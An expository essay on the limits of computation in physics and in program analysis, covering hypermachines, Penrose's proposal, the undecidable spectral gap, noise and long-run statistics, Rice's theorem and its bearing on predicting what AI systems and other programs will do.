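The ten "hypermachines" in Ord's survey use resources such as infinite memory, infinitely many steps, and information that no program could generate.

The Zeno machine needs infinitely many steps, each taking half as long as the one before. If the first step takes a minute, then by step 69 each step is too short for light to cross an atom, and by step 151 it is shorter than the Planck time of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Another approach is to run the computer at normal speed in a suitable space-time. Barrow, in *Gödel and Physics*, notes that the structure of space-time determines what computers can ultimately do. Some solutions of Einstein's equations allow a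 computer to run forever while an observer elsewhere, for whom only a finite time passes, can receive a signal from any moment of the run. If the computer is set to signal when a program halts and no signal has arrived by a known deadline, the observer knows that the program never halts. The computer would need unlimited memory and would have to run forever without a fault. John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that signals from late in the run could also arrive with enough energy to destroy the receiver.

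Other designs depend on a physical quantity with an exact real value. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann showed that neural networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can, if their connection strengths can be any real numbers. If the strengths are fractions, the networks can compute no more than a Turing machine can. The logician Martin Davis objected that the networks produce non-computable output only because someone has given them non-computable connection strengths.

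Davis's objection is a convincing reply to anyone who claims to have found a new method of computing. But a number like S could still occur in nature, perhaps as a physical constant, and the difficulty would then be measuring enough of its digits. The objection also does not apply to the Zeno machine, which starts from an ordinary program and, if it fails, fails because of physics. With the wave equation, Weihrauch's third attempt fails in just the way Davis describes, because the builder would have to put in the non-computable slopes, even though the initial height is computable.

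### Penrose's proposal

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks that non-computable physical processes occur in the human brain. His argument, in books from 1989 and 1994, begins with Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that this sentence is true, and infers that no program captures their understanding. He proposes that the physical basis is the collapse of the quantum state, in which several coexisting possibilities give way to one outcome. In his account, gravity causes the collapse after a time of about ħ/E, where E is an energy that measures how differently the possibilities distribute mass. He thinks the outcome involves something non-computable rather than pure chance.

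The first part of the argument has a well-known gap. A mathematician can see that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, but a program can derive that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody has shown this for a system that captured all of human mathematical reasoning.

The physical part is also incomplete. Penrose's formula for the collapse time is computable, but he has not stated the rule that would determine the outcomes. An experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, published in 2020, tested for the faint radiation predicted by a simple version of gravitational collapse and excluded that version. Penrose denies that collapse has to produce such radiation. Confirming his collapse time would not show whether the outcomes are non-computable in any sense beyond that in which the tosses of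 a fair coin are. So far, the statistics of quantum measurements agree with probabilities that programs can compute. Penrose, as quoted by Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, acknowledges that computability has had a "very limited impact" on physics but expects this to change.

### A box that solves the halting problem

Suppose a company sells a box that takes any program and its input and, within a minute, displays "halts" or "never halts". To check an answer, an agent can run the program and wait.

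| Display | If the program does halt | If the program never halts |
|---|---|---|
| "halts" | A long enough run confirms the answer | No run confirms or refutes the answer |
| "never halts" | A long enough run refutes the answer | No run confirms or refutes the answer |

For example, a program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the box displays "never halts", further searching could only disprove that answer, and computers have already searched beyond 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding such a number. A mathematical proof could confirm the answer. Proofs of this kind are easy for some programs, such as one that returns to an exact earlier configuration. But no reliable system of proof can show that every program that never halts does so, because a computer could then solve the halting problem by searching through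 the system's proofs.

The table also shows that running a program can never expose a false "halts". A better box would display the number of steps the program takes to halt, so that the agent could check the answer by running the program for that many steps. The agent could then refute any false answer, though the run might take longer than the agent has.

A fake box might run each program for a trillion steps and display "never halts" if the program is still running. The agent can expose this fake with a program that counts to two trillion and stops. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable gives a similar test for any fake that always answers. Suppose the agent suspects that the box is running a program F. The agent can write the program D from that proof with F in place of H, so that D does the opposite of what F outputs about it. The agent then runs F to get its output about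 D, which reveals what D really does, and asks the box about D. If the box answers correctly, it is not running F.

In this way an agent can rule out any fake it can describe, one after another, but never all of them, since some program will always match the record so far. The same is true of a pocket calculator, which nobody has tried on every pair of numbers, yet people trust calculators. The one difference is that anyone with enough patience can check any single answer from a calculator. If the box had withstood years of attempts to fool it, it would be reasonable to rely on it for questions like those in the tests. Believing that it is right about every program would require more, such as a well-tested physical theory of how it works.

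An agent can use the box without that further belief, just as it can use a thermometer without a theory of heat. Suppose a computing job would be worth £10,000 if it finished, and running it for as long as the agent is willing to wait would cost £100. The box displays "never halts". If the chance that the box is wrong is p, running the job brings in at most £10,000 × p on average, so the agent should cancel the job whenever p is below 1%. A good record on similar jobs could justify an estimate that low.

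The agent's own program would still be finite and ordinary. In the 1930s, Turing described such a program combined with an oracle, and this combination is the first hypermachine on Ord's list. If the box were a true halting oracle, the agent could use it to win every bet on the lamp that lights up for halting programs. An agent that can consult a non-computable process can therefore predict more than it could alone, even though no program could replace the process.

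### The evidence for the physical thesis

Nobody has shown that any process in tested physics computes something a Turing machine cannot. As Ord argues, the lack of an example is weak evidence for the physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that no physical process can do this. Proofs that particular laws are computable support the thesis somewhat better.

Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, cites John Baez's 1983 proof that a program can compute how a quantum system changes over time when its particles, however many there are, attract or repel each other electrically. Pratt infers that the negative result about waves depends on classical physics. This seems only partly right, because classical waves are also computable when the distance between them is measured by energy. Quantum theory's standard measure of the size of a state stays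 constant as an isolated system evolves, so the evolution is already bounded under that measure. Weihrauch mentions a similar proof by Zhong for a single particle under an external force. Selivanova and Selivanov (2017), in *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-Value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems*, proved that solutions are computable for a class of equations that physicists use for sound, elastic materials and electromagnetism, including what happens at certain kinds of boundary.

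None of these proofs covers quantum gravity, which has no complete and accepted theory. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe a possible exception there, which Robert Geroch and James Hartle proposed in 1986. In one approach, a prediction is a sum over all possible histories of the universe, including all possible shapes of four-dimensional space-time. The calculation would involve deciding whether two descriptions give the same shape, and no program can do this in every case. Geroch and Hartle acknowledged that the theory's mathematics was not yet complete.

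If a theory of this kind were true, the averages it predicts would be non-computable, unlike those for a fair coin. For any single prediction to a given number of decimals, some program would still print the right digits. But physicists would have no general method for finding that program, and might need a new idea each time they wanted a more accurate answer.

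## Undecidable questions about worlds with computable laws

If a world has a computable law and a program can generate its starting state, an agent can simulate it for any finite number of steps. But some questions concern the whole future, such as whether a certain event will ever happen, and a finite simulation may not settle them, however long it runs.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a small example. Its world is an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead in the next generation. Influence spreads by at most one cell per generation, so a program can work out the state of a cell after 100 generations from the starting state of the 201 by 201 square centred on it.

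One pattern of five live cells, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid by one cell every four generations. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and colliding gliders can act as logic gates. Conway and others used gliders to show that a starting pattern can run any computer program. So for any program P, we can build a pattern that runs P and, if P halts, sends a glider to a chosen cell that would otherwise stay dead. No program can determine, for every pattern, whether a chosen cell ever comes alive, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

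This result depends on the grid being infinite. A 10 by 10 grid whose opposite edges join has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so every pattern must return to an earlier state within that many generations and then repeat. A program could run the pattern until the first repetition and check whether the chosen cell had come alive.

### How the proofs work

Most undecidability results in physics follow the same plan, which Perales-Eceiza and colleagues trace back to Turing's universal machine. A researcher embeds a universal computer in a physical system so that some property of the system depends on whether the computer halts. Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, gives the plan a general form. To show that no program can decide which systems in a class have a property, one needs a computable recipe that turns each program into a system in the class.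 The system must have the property if and only if the program halts. Anyone who could decide the property could then decide whether any given program halts, by applying the recipe and testing the resulting system.

Few natural systems look like a Turing machine, so researchers often embed something else that can imitate one, such as a set of tiles, a cellular automaton like the Game of Life, or a polynomial equation to be solved in whole numbers.

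A proof of this kind rules out a single method for the whole class, but it also limits what can be proved about individual systems. Any axioms that a program can list and that prove only correct answers must leave infinitely many cases without a proof either way, just as no reliable system of proof covers every program that never halts. For example, a Turing machine can search for a contradiction in ZFC, the set theory on which most of mathematics rests, and halt if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove this. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described such a machine with 7,910 internal states. Applying the recipe to a machine like this gives a specific physical system with a question that ZFC leaves open. A new axiom could settle that question, but the same argument would then apply to the larger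 set of axioms.

### A particle in a box of mirrors

The Game of Life needs an unlimited number of cells to simulate a universal Turing machine. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle in a closed box can also simulate one, if the box contains suitably placed flat and parabolic mirrors.

The particle's position stores the tape. Suppose the tape contains only 0s and 1s. The binary digits of one coordinate, x, record the symbols from the machine's head rightwards, and the digits of another coordinate, y, record the symbols to the left of the head. When the head moves one square to the right, the first digit of x must become the first digit of y. So x doubles and loses its whole-number part, as in the doubling map, while y halves and gains the digit that x lost. Curved mirrors can do this stretching and squeezing. Other mirrors send the particle to different parts of the box depending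 on its first digits, so the next step can depend on the symbol under the head. The machine halts if the particle enters a certain region.

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that virtually any question about the particle's long-term behaviour is undecidable. This problem is different from chaos. The doubling map is chaotic, but an agent that knows the starting point as an exact fraction can answer any question about the long run, because the point eventually repeats a fixed cycle. In Moore's box, even knowing the starting point exactly gives the agent no general method for finding out whether the particle will ever enter the region.

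This result needs infinite precision. If each square of the tape takes up one binary digit and the box is a metre wide, the 116th square on one side of the head already corresponds to a distance near the Planck length. Moore's computer needs more digits of precision for a larger memory, whereas the computer that Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed in 1982, made of colliding frictionless balls, needs more balls.

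### The spectral gap

The best-known recent result concerns the spectral gap of quantum materials, which is the difference in energy between a system's lowest-energy state (its ground state) and the next energy level. The gap determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures, and it vanishes at certain phase transitions.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) considers square lattices of L × L identical quantum particles. Each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours, by the same rule everywhere, so three finite matrices specify the whole system. The paper calls a system gapped if it has a single ground state and the next energy level stays at least some fixed positive amount above it for all sufficiently large L. It calls a system gapless if the energy levels above the ground state merge, as L goes to infinity, into a continuous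 range that starts at the ground state. Some systems fit neither definition.

For every whole number n, they constructed a rule for which the system is gapped, with a gap of at least 1, if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if the machine never halts. The interactions have a strength of at most 1, so a gap of at least 1 is large, and the difficulty of telling the two cases apart does not come from borderline cases.

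Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe a simpler construction with tiles that shows how a fixed property such as the lowest energy can depend on the outcome of a computation. A Wang tile is a square with a colour on each edge, and two tiles may lie next to each other only if their touching edges match. One can design tiles so that each row represents the tape and head of a Turing machine at one moment, and the colours force the next row to represent the following moment. If the set includes no tile for the halted state and the first row is fixed, the tiles can fill the rest of the half-plane only if the machine never halts. Suppose each particle in a lattice has one possible state per tile, and each mismatched pair of neighbours adds one unit of energy. The lowest energy is then 0 at every size of lattice if the machine runs forever, and at least 1 for large enough lattices if it halts.

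For the spectral gap, Cubitt and colleagues use Feynman's idea of a quantum state that combines all the moments of a computation. The computation begins by reading the digits of n from an angle in the interaction rule. They give the halted state a little extra energy, but with a single computation this extra energy would shrink towards zero as the lattice grows. They therefore add a layer of tiles that form squares of ever larger sizes, and place a copy of the computation along an edge of each square. If the machine halts, the number of squares big enough to contain the whole run grows with the area of the lattice, so the total extra energy grows without limit. If it never halts, the energy of this part of the system stays below zero.

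They then attach this construction to a system known to be gapless and add one separate state with energy 0. If the machine halts, the growing energy lifts every other state well above the separate one, which leaves a gap. If it does not halt, the gapless system supplies the lowest energies, so there is no gap.

The result concerns the limit in which the lattice grows without end. For any fixed L, the gap is the difference between two eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and a program can compute it to any accuracy. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular materials. For example, Ian Affleck and others proved that the AKLT model, a chain of quantum particles, has a gap.

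Researchers later extended the result to one-dimensional chains of particles. Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved that it is also undecidable whether a chain settles into thermal equilibrium, and Tachikawa proved the same about whether certain quantum field theories keep a symmetry between two kinds of particle.

### What the infinite limit means for a finite crystal

Tachikawa argues that these theorems are relevant to real crystals, even though every real crystal is finite, because the amount of computation needed to find a quantum system's properties grows exponentially with its size. Describing even a 10 by 10 lattice of the simplest quantum particles takes a matrix with about 10³⁰ rows. The gap of such a lattice is computable, but calculating it with a general-purpose method is far beyond any actual computer.

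The infinite case also limits what an agent can learn from small lattices. Suppose the embedded machine halts, but only after a very long run. Small lattices have no squares big enough for the whole run, so the gap that shows the machine halts appears only in larger ones. No program can calculate, from the interaction rule alone, a size that is always large enough to reveal the final behaviour. If one could, an agent could find out whether the machine halts by computing the gap at that size.

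The required size can be enormous even when the description is short. One Turing machine with five internal states and two symbols halts after 47,176,870 steps. Another, with six states and two symbols, halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. A physicist who finds that the gap shrinks steadily as L goes from 5 to 10 to 15 therefore has no general guarantee that it will keep shrinking. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues similarly point out that undecidability in the limit can show up in large finite systems as surprising behaviour, sometimes of a qualitatively new kind, that is still computable in principle.

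An agent that has the crystal in front of it can measure it. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues stress that undecidability is a feature of the mathematical model, and that a measurement on the real system must give a definite value. The crystal is still not a halting oracle, because it has a finite number of atoms. Measuring it reveals how a lattice of that size behaves, while the halting problem corresponds to the behaviour of an infinite lattice. For most decisions about the crystal, the agent needs to know how it behaves at its actual size.

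### Whether undecidability rules out a simulated universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much stronger conclusion from results like these. They assume that a computational theory of quantum gravity would be a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list and rules of inference that a program can apply. They also assume that physicists would derive space-time itself from the axioms. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

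1. By Gödel's theorem, such a system leaves some true statements unproved.
2. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the detailed state of a particular black hole.
3. A complete theory therefore needs something beyond algorithms. They propose an external "truth predicate", a label that marks statements as true according to axioms that no program can list.
4. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it can reproduce at most the part of physics that the formal system can derive.
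5. The universe therefore cannot be a simulation.

Gödel's theorem does support step 1. Faizal and colleagues also appeal to a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, but they overstate it. Chaitin's theorem concerns statements about complexity, such as the claim that no program shorter than a string s prints s. Faizal and colleagues take it to mean that a theory cannot decide any statement whose shortest description exceeds a certain length. But if s is a very long random string, "s = s" has no short description, and any reasonable theory proves it.

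Gödel's theorem is not enough to establish step 2. It guarantees that some statement of arithmetic has no proof, but it does not show that the state of a black hole is among the unproved statements. If that state amounts to finitely many bits, some program prints it even if nobody can derive it from the laws alone, as is also true of the arrangement of books on a shelf.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short independent preprint, disputes step 4. A computer that simulates a world applies the world's rules to the world's present state, and it does not first have to prove theorems about where the rules will lead. Redden's example is the Game of Life, where no program can decide for every pattern whether it will ever settle down, yet any laptop can run the patterns. The reason Faizal and colleagues give would rule out a simulation only if getting from one state of the world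 to the next required solving an undecidable problem.

This reply seems correct, and it does not depend on the preprint's standing, because anyone can check that the Game of Life has both features. Redden also says that the Church-Turing thesis is why nobody has shown a stronger machine to be physically possible. That claim is weaker, because only the physical version of the thesis would rule out such machines, and that version is disputed.

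Faizal and colleagues could answer that physics already contains undecidable properties, and they cite the spectral gap and thermal equilibrium as evidence that their truth predicate operates in nature. But the undecidable property belongs to a model of an infinite lattice, and no experiment has been done on such a lattice. A program can in principle compute whether a finite sample has a gap of a given size. They also rely on Penrose's argument about mathematical understanding, an early version of which came from J. R. Lucas, so their case has the same gap in its reasoning.

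A weaker version of their claim is true. If a theory of everything has to prove every truth it can express, and it can express arithmetic, then no theory with listable axioms can qualify. But physicists looking for such a theory usually want the laws from which the world's behaviour follows. The Game of Life has a complete theory in that sense, and it fits in a few sentences. Our universe might still be impossible to simulate exactly, because it has a non-computable law or because its states form a continuum, but neither follows from Gödel's theorem.

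A follow-up paper, *Undecidability in Spacetime Geometry via the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (Mir, Marino and colleagues, 2026), tries to connect undecidability to gravity more directly. It uses a conjectured correspondence between certain theories of gravity and theories without gravity on the boundary of the same space-time. Starting from the spectral-gap construction, it describes a boundary theory in which whether a machine halts determines which of two space-time geometries appears. If every step of this translation works, a question about the shape of space-time is undecidable. The construction needs an endless lattice and a limit in which the number of fields goes to infinity, so the same distinction applies, and the result does not show that nature has to solve the halting problem in order to evolve.

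### Noise and long-run statistics

Moore's particle can compute only if every digit of its position is preserved from one bounce to the next. Real systems are subject to small random disturbances. Braverman and colleagues studied how these disturbances affect the undecidability of a system's long-run statistics, such as the share of time it spends in each region.

An invariant measure is a probability distribution over states that stays the same when every state moves forward by one step. In symbols, μ is invariant under a law f if μ(f⁻¹(A)) = μ(A) for every region A, where f⁻¹(A) is the set of states that f sends into A. The uniform distribution is invariant under the doubling map. For example, the points that land between 0 and 0.1 come from the intervals 0 to 0.05 and 0.5 to 0.55, whose lengths add up to 0.1. Another invariant measure of the same map gives probability 1/3 to each of the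 points 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which the map sends to one another in a cycle. An invariant measure is ergodic if it is not a mixture of other invariant measures.

Without noise, a system's long-run statistics can be uncomputable. Braverman and colleagues cite a proof that some one-dimensional systems have a computable law but no computable invariant measure. Forecasters of such a system could not fall back on its long-run statistics, as weather forecasters fall back on the climate when a day is too distant to predict in detail.

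They then add noise, so that at each step the state moves from x to f(x) and then to a random point near f(x). The typical size of this disturbance is ε. They prove three theorems about systems that move in discrete steps.

| Theorem | Conditions on the system | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computable law on a compact (closed and bounded) region of finite-dimensional space | Uniform within distance ε, for almost every ε | Programs can compute all the ergodic measures |
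| B | As in A, with a law that a program can compute in polynomial time, and only one invariant measure | Uniform within distance ε | The time needed is at most polynomial in 1/α, where α is the permitted error |
| C | A law whose relevant integrals a program can compute in polynomial time; proved in detail for one dimension | Gaussian, of size ε | For errors δ below the noise level, the time is at most polynomial in the number of digits required |

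"Almost every" in Theorem A means all but countably many noise levels. As the noise grows, separate patterns of long-run behaviour, called ergodic measures, can merge, and the program in the proof may never finish at the levels where their number changes. Uniform noise on a compact region allows only finitely many ergodic measures, because each one covers at least a ball of radius ε. Theorem B assumes unique ergodicity, meaning that there is only one. In Theorem C, the Gaussian noise guarantees unique ergodicity because it can carry the state from anywhere to anywhere.

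Under Theorem B, each extra decimal place can multiply the running time by a fixed factor, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of places. Under Theorem C, doubling the number of places multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor, because Gaussian noise smooths out all detail below its own scale, and smooth functions are easy to approximate.

### Why individual paths get harder and averages get easier

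The doubling map shows both effects. Suppose that the point starts at exactly 1/7. Without noise, an agent can forecast its position forever, and the point spends two-thirds of its time in the left half of the interval. Now suppose that each step adds a random error of up to 2⁻³⁰. Even if the agent measures the starting point exactly, the forecast fails after about 30 steps, as it did when the agent knew only 30 digits of the starting point. But if we treat the interval as a circle, the long-run share of time in the left half is now 1/2 for every starting point.

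Noise erases the fine digits in which a system such as Moore's box would store a long tape. If the box is a metre wide and the noise is about a nanometre, only about 30 binary digits of each coordinate survive from one step to the next. The system then behaves much like one with finitely many states and random moves between them. A program can divide the space into small cells, calculate the chance of moving from each cell to each other cell, and use these chances to work out how often the system visits each cell in the long run. Suppose there are just two cells, with a 0.1 chance of moving from left to right at each step and a 0.3 chance of moving back. The system then spends three-quarters of its time on the left, because the moves in the two directions balance only at that ratio.

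Noise also changes the question. Without it, an agent may want to know whether the particle will ever enter the region that represents halting. With Gaussian noise on a compact space, the particle enters that region with probability one, because an unlikely series of disturbances will eventually take it there. The useful question is then how often it enters, which an invariant measure describes. The theorems therefore show that the original halting problem has little to do with the long-run behaviour of these noisy systems, but they do not solve it.

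### Memory and the cost of prediction

A computable answer can still be very expensive. Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2018), in *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, studied how much memory a program needs to find the long-run statistics under Gaussian noise. For laws that are not themselves hard to compute, they found that memory polynomial in

log(1/ε) + log log(1/δ)

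is enough, where δ is again the permitted error. They also proved that some systems need memory at least proportional to this sum, so the bound cannot be much improved.

The term log(1/ε) is roughly the number of digits that survive the noise, which is the system's memory. Their result supports what they call the space-bounded Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a physical system able to preserve M bits from one moment to the next can perform only computations that a Turing machine can do with memory polynomial in M. This is stronger than the ordinary physical Church-Turing thesis because it limits how much memory the Turing machine needs. It remains a conjecture for physical systems in general.

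Even a system with little memory can take a long time to analyse, because M bits of memory give about 2ᴹ distinguishable states and a program may have to work through a large share of them. One coordinate with 30 surviving binary digits gives about a billion states, which a laptop can handle. Ten such coordinates give 300 bits and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A litre of air contains around 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with six numbers for its position and velocity. If a noisy system that large meets the theorems' conditions, they guarantee that some program could compute its long-run statistics, but an agent could not run a program that treats every molecule separately.

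### Computers that withstand noise

Ordinary computers work despite physical noise. A memory chip stores each bit as one of two well-separated levels of charge, so a small disturbance does not turn a 0 into a 1, and the circuits restore the level before errors build up. Braverman and colleagues raise this as a counterpoint to their theorems. A computer with unlimited storage could simulate any Turing machine despite noise, and questions about its long-run behaviour would be undecidable.

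Such a computer would not meet the conditions of the theorems. It gets more memory by adding chips, and each chip adds dimensions to the space of states, so unlimited storage means infinitely many dimensions. Moore's particle gets more memory by using finer digits of the same few coordinates, which is why noise disrupts its computation. Cellular automata can also withstand noise if they have unlimited space. Péter Gács proved in 2001 that a specially designed one-dimensional automaton can keep computing reliably even though every cell makes occasional random errors.

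Braverman and colleagues conjecture that in finite-dimensional systems, non-computable phenomena never withstand noise. Theorem A proves this for one kind of phenomenon, the ergodic measures of systems that move in discrete steps within a compact region. The general conjecture remains unproved, and a precise version would have to specify which systems and which noise it covers. In 2005 Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu constructed a system with only a few coordinates that imitates Turing machines despite small errors. Its coordinates can grow without limit, so it can store an entire tape as one very large whole number, and an error well below 1/2 does not turn one whole number into another. A bounded system cannot store tapes this way because its coordinates cannot grow without limit. Braverman and colleagues knew of no way to build a finite-dimensional system that imitates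 a Turing machine robustly, and a bounded example that withstood random noise would be the clearest evidence against their conjecture.

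## What Rice's theorem does and does not establish

The undecidable questions in the previous section concern physical systems that contain a computer. An agent may also need to know what ordinary programs will do, including the programs that control other agents. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, H. Gordon Rice proved that no single program can answer such questions for every program. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this to mean that nobody can know in advance how an advanced AI system will behave, which is a much stronger claim.

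### The theorem and its proof

A program may return an output for some inputs and run forever on others, so it computes a partial function, which has a value only for the inputs on which the program halts. A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. By Rice's theorem, for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program and always halt with the correct answer about whether that program has the property.

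"Returns the square of every number" is a property of this kind. Suppose a checker could recognise every squaring program. To find out whether a program P halts on an input i, we could write a program T that runs P on i, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input. If P halts on i, T is a squaring program. If P runs forever, T never returns anything. The checker needs only T's text, so we could learn from its verdict whether P halts on i without running T. No program can work that out in every case, so no such checker can exist.

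The same proof works for any other non-trivial semantic property. Let N be a program that never returns anything, and suppose N lacks the property. (If N has it, we use the opposite property, since a checker for one also serves for the other.) Some program B has the property. T now runs P on i and then does whatever B does. So T computes the same function as B if P halts on i, and the same function as N if it does not.

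Rice's theorem assumes that the checker must handle every program, that the property is semantic and non-trivial, and that the checker always halts with the right answer. If we relax any of these conditions, a checker may exist.

### Relaxing the conditions

For any question about one particular program, and for any finite set of questions, some program gives the right answer, but we may not know which one. It is easy to tell that the program "return 0" halts. Nobody knows whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and stops when it finds one, ever halts. A program that searches in the same way for a contradiction in ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, never halts if ZFC is consistent, but in that case ZFC cannot prove that it never halts.

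Another approach is to restrict the programming language. A reply to the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives Coq and Idris as examples of languages whose type systems accept only programs that halt. In Idris this applies only to functions that pass an optional check. Coq ensures halting mainly by letting a function call itself only on a smaller part of its input. Such a language leaves out some programs that always halt, including an interpreter for the language itself. If it included one, Cantor's diagonal method would yield a program in the language that differed from every program in the language, which is impossible.

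Some questions about programs remain undecidable even when every program is guaranteed to halt. For any program P, we can write a function in Coq that takes a number n, simulates P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This function always halts, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when P never halts. So no checker can decide, for every function in Coq, whether it always returns 0, because such a checker would solve the halting problem.

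A restriction on size can also help. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) proves that a program can decide halting for all reversible Turing machines with at most two internal states, however many symbols they use. (A machine is reversible if each of its configurations can arise from at most one earlier one.)

Some properties are not semantic. "Halts on input 0 within a million steps" is one, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. A checker can decide it by running the program for a million steps. "Contains no loops" is another, and a checker can decide it by reading the code. Many practical tools check for a feature of the code that guarantees good behaviour. They never accept a program that would misbehave, but they reject some programs that would behave well.

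A checker may also output "unknown". *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) describes one that simulates the program for a fixed number of steps. It outputs "halts" if the program stops, "never halts" if the program returns to an earlier configuration, and "unknown" otherwise. Valmari shows that every checker of this type fails on infinitely many programs, but that no single program makes all of them fail. Adding the right answer for one more program always gives a better checker.

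The remaining case is a machine with finite memory. If a program has L bits of memory, including its current place in the code, and receives no further input, it has at most 2ᴸ configurations. If it is still running after 2ᴸ steps, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will never halt. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one. For halting, this overstates the memory required, since a simulation with a step counter needs little more than 2L bits. The real problem is time. The paper treats 2⁸⁰ steps as tractable, but that is the limit for a program with only 80 bits of memory, enough for ten characters of text, and running that many steps at a billion per second would take 38 million years.

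### What finitely many outputs can confirm

A weaker kind of checker must confirm the property whenever a program has it, but may run forever when the program lacks it. The Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that such a checker can exist for a semantic property only if, whenever a program has the property, finitely many of its outputs are enough to guarantee it. Any other program that gives the same outputs for those inputs must then have the property too.

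Halting on every input fails this test, since no finite list of outputs guarantees that a program will halt on the next input. No checker can confirm this property, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a program T that, on input n, runs P for n steps, then loops forever if P has halted and returns 0 otherwise. T halts on every input exactly when P never halts, so a checker that could confirm that T halts on every input could also confirm that P never halts. If P does halt, running it confirms that, so running P alongside the checker would solve the halting problem. The general proof has the same form.

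| Property of a program | Can a general checker confirm it? | Can a general checker refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a forbidden command on some input | Yes | No |
| Never outputs a forbidden command | No | Yes |
| Halts on every input | No | No |
| Returns the square of every number | No | No |

A checker can search in rounds for an input that makes a program output a forbidden command. In each round, it adds a new input and runs the program for a few more steps on every input added so far. If any input produces the command, the checker will eventually find it. But no general checker can confirm that the command never appears for every program where that is true.

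### Deciding halting for most programs

An agent might be able to ignore the hard cases if they were rare. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, which first appeared in 2006, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) prove a result of this kind for Turing machines with two symbols and a tape that has a left end. A machine with n states has 2n instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. They assume that each instruction is chosen at random.

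As long as such a machine keeps entering new states, its head is equally likely to move left or right at each step, so its path is a random walk. A random walk that starts at the left end of the tape will eventually step off it with probability one, which stops the computation. If n is large, the machine will almost certainly step off before it repeats a state. A checker can simulate each machine for at most n steps and give a verdict whenever the machine halts or falls off the tape before repeating a state. As n grows, the share of machines that this settles approaches 100%.

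The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because the head cannot fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov find this dependence on the type of machine unsatisfactory. What they can prove for every type of tape is much weaker. A machine never halts if none of its instructions leads to the halting state. Each instruction avoids that state with probability n/(n + 1), so the share of such machines is

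(n/(n + 1))²ⁿ,

which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%. *Generic case completeness* (2016) lists as an open problem whether some checker can settle almost all machines with two-way tapes.

Even with a one-way tape, no checker can decide halting on any set of machines that leaves out only an exponentially shrinking share as the machines grow. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) prove this in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, along with a version of Rice's theorem for such sets. A mild change in the rules can reverse the original result. *On the generic undecidability of the halting problem for normalized Turing machines* (2017) restricts how a machine's table may number its states, which does not reduce what the machines can compute, and proves that no checker then decides halting for almost all of them.

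Valmari describes results like Hamkins and Miasnikov's as an "anomaly stealing the result", meaning that the proof works for a reason that has little to do with the problem's difficulty. He illustrates this with a version of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Adding spaces converts any ordinary C++ program to this language, so it can express everything C++ can. But almost every long program in it halts immediately, so a checker that recognises those programs will seldom output "unknown".

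For C++ without comments and with unlimited memory, Valmari proves that for every checker, the share of programs and inputs on which it outputs "unknown" stays above some positive level for all large enough sizes. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, prove a similar result for optimal languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. In such a language, no program much shorter than n bits can print the number of halting programs with up to n bits. A checker that made very few errors would make such a program possible, because the program could use the checker's verdicts and store only a correction for the errors.

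None of these results gives an agent a useful estimate of how often a checker will fail in practice. They all concern programs picked at random from everything a language allows, while the programs an agent meets were usually written for a purpose.

### Reading another agent's source code

Thought experiments in decision theory often assume that one agent, A, can read the source code of another, B, and work out what B will do. The forum post mentioned above objects that, by Rice's theorem, no A can do this reliably for an arbitrary B. The post suggests that A therefore could not blackmail B, because A could not find out which decision theory B uses, and that B could not even find out its own. One reply points out that the theorem allows proofs about specific programs. Another objects that the post's reasoning would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.

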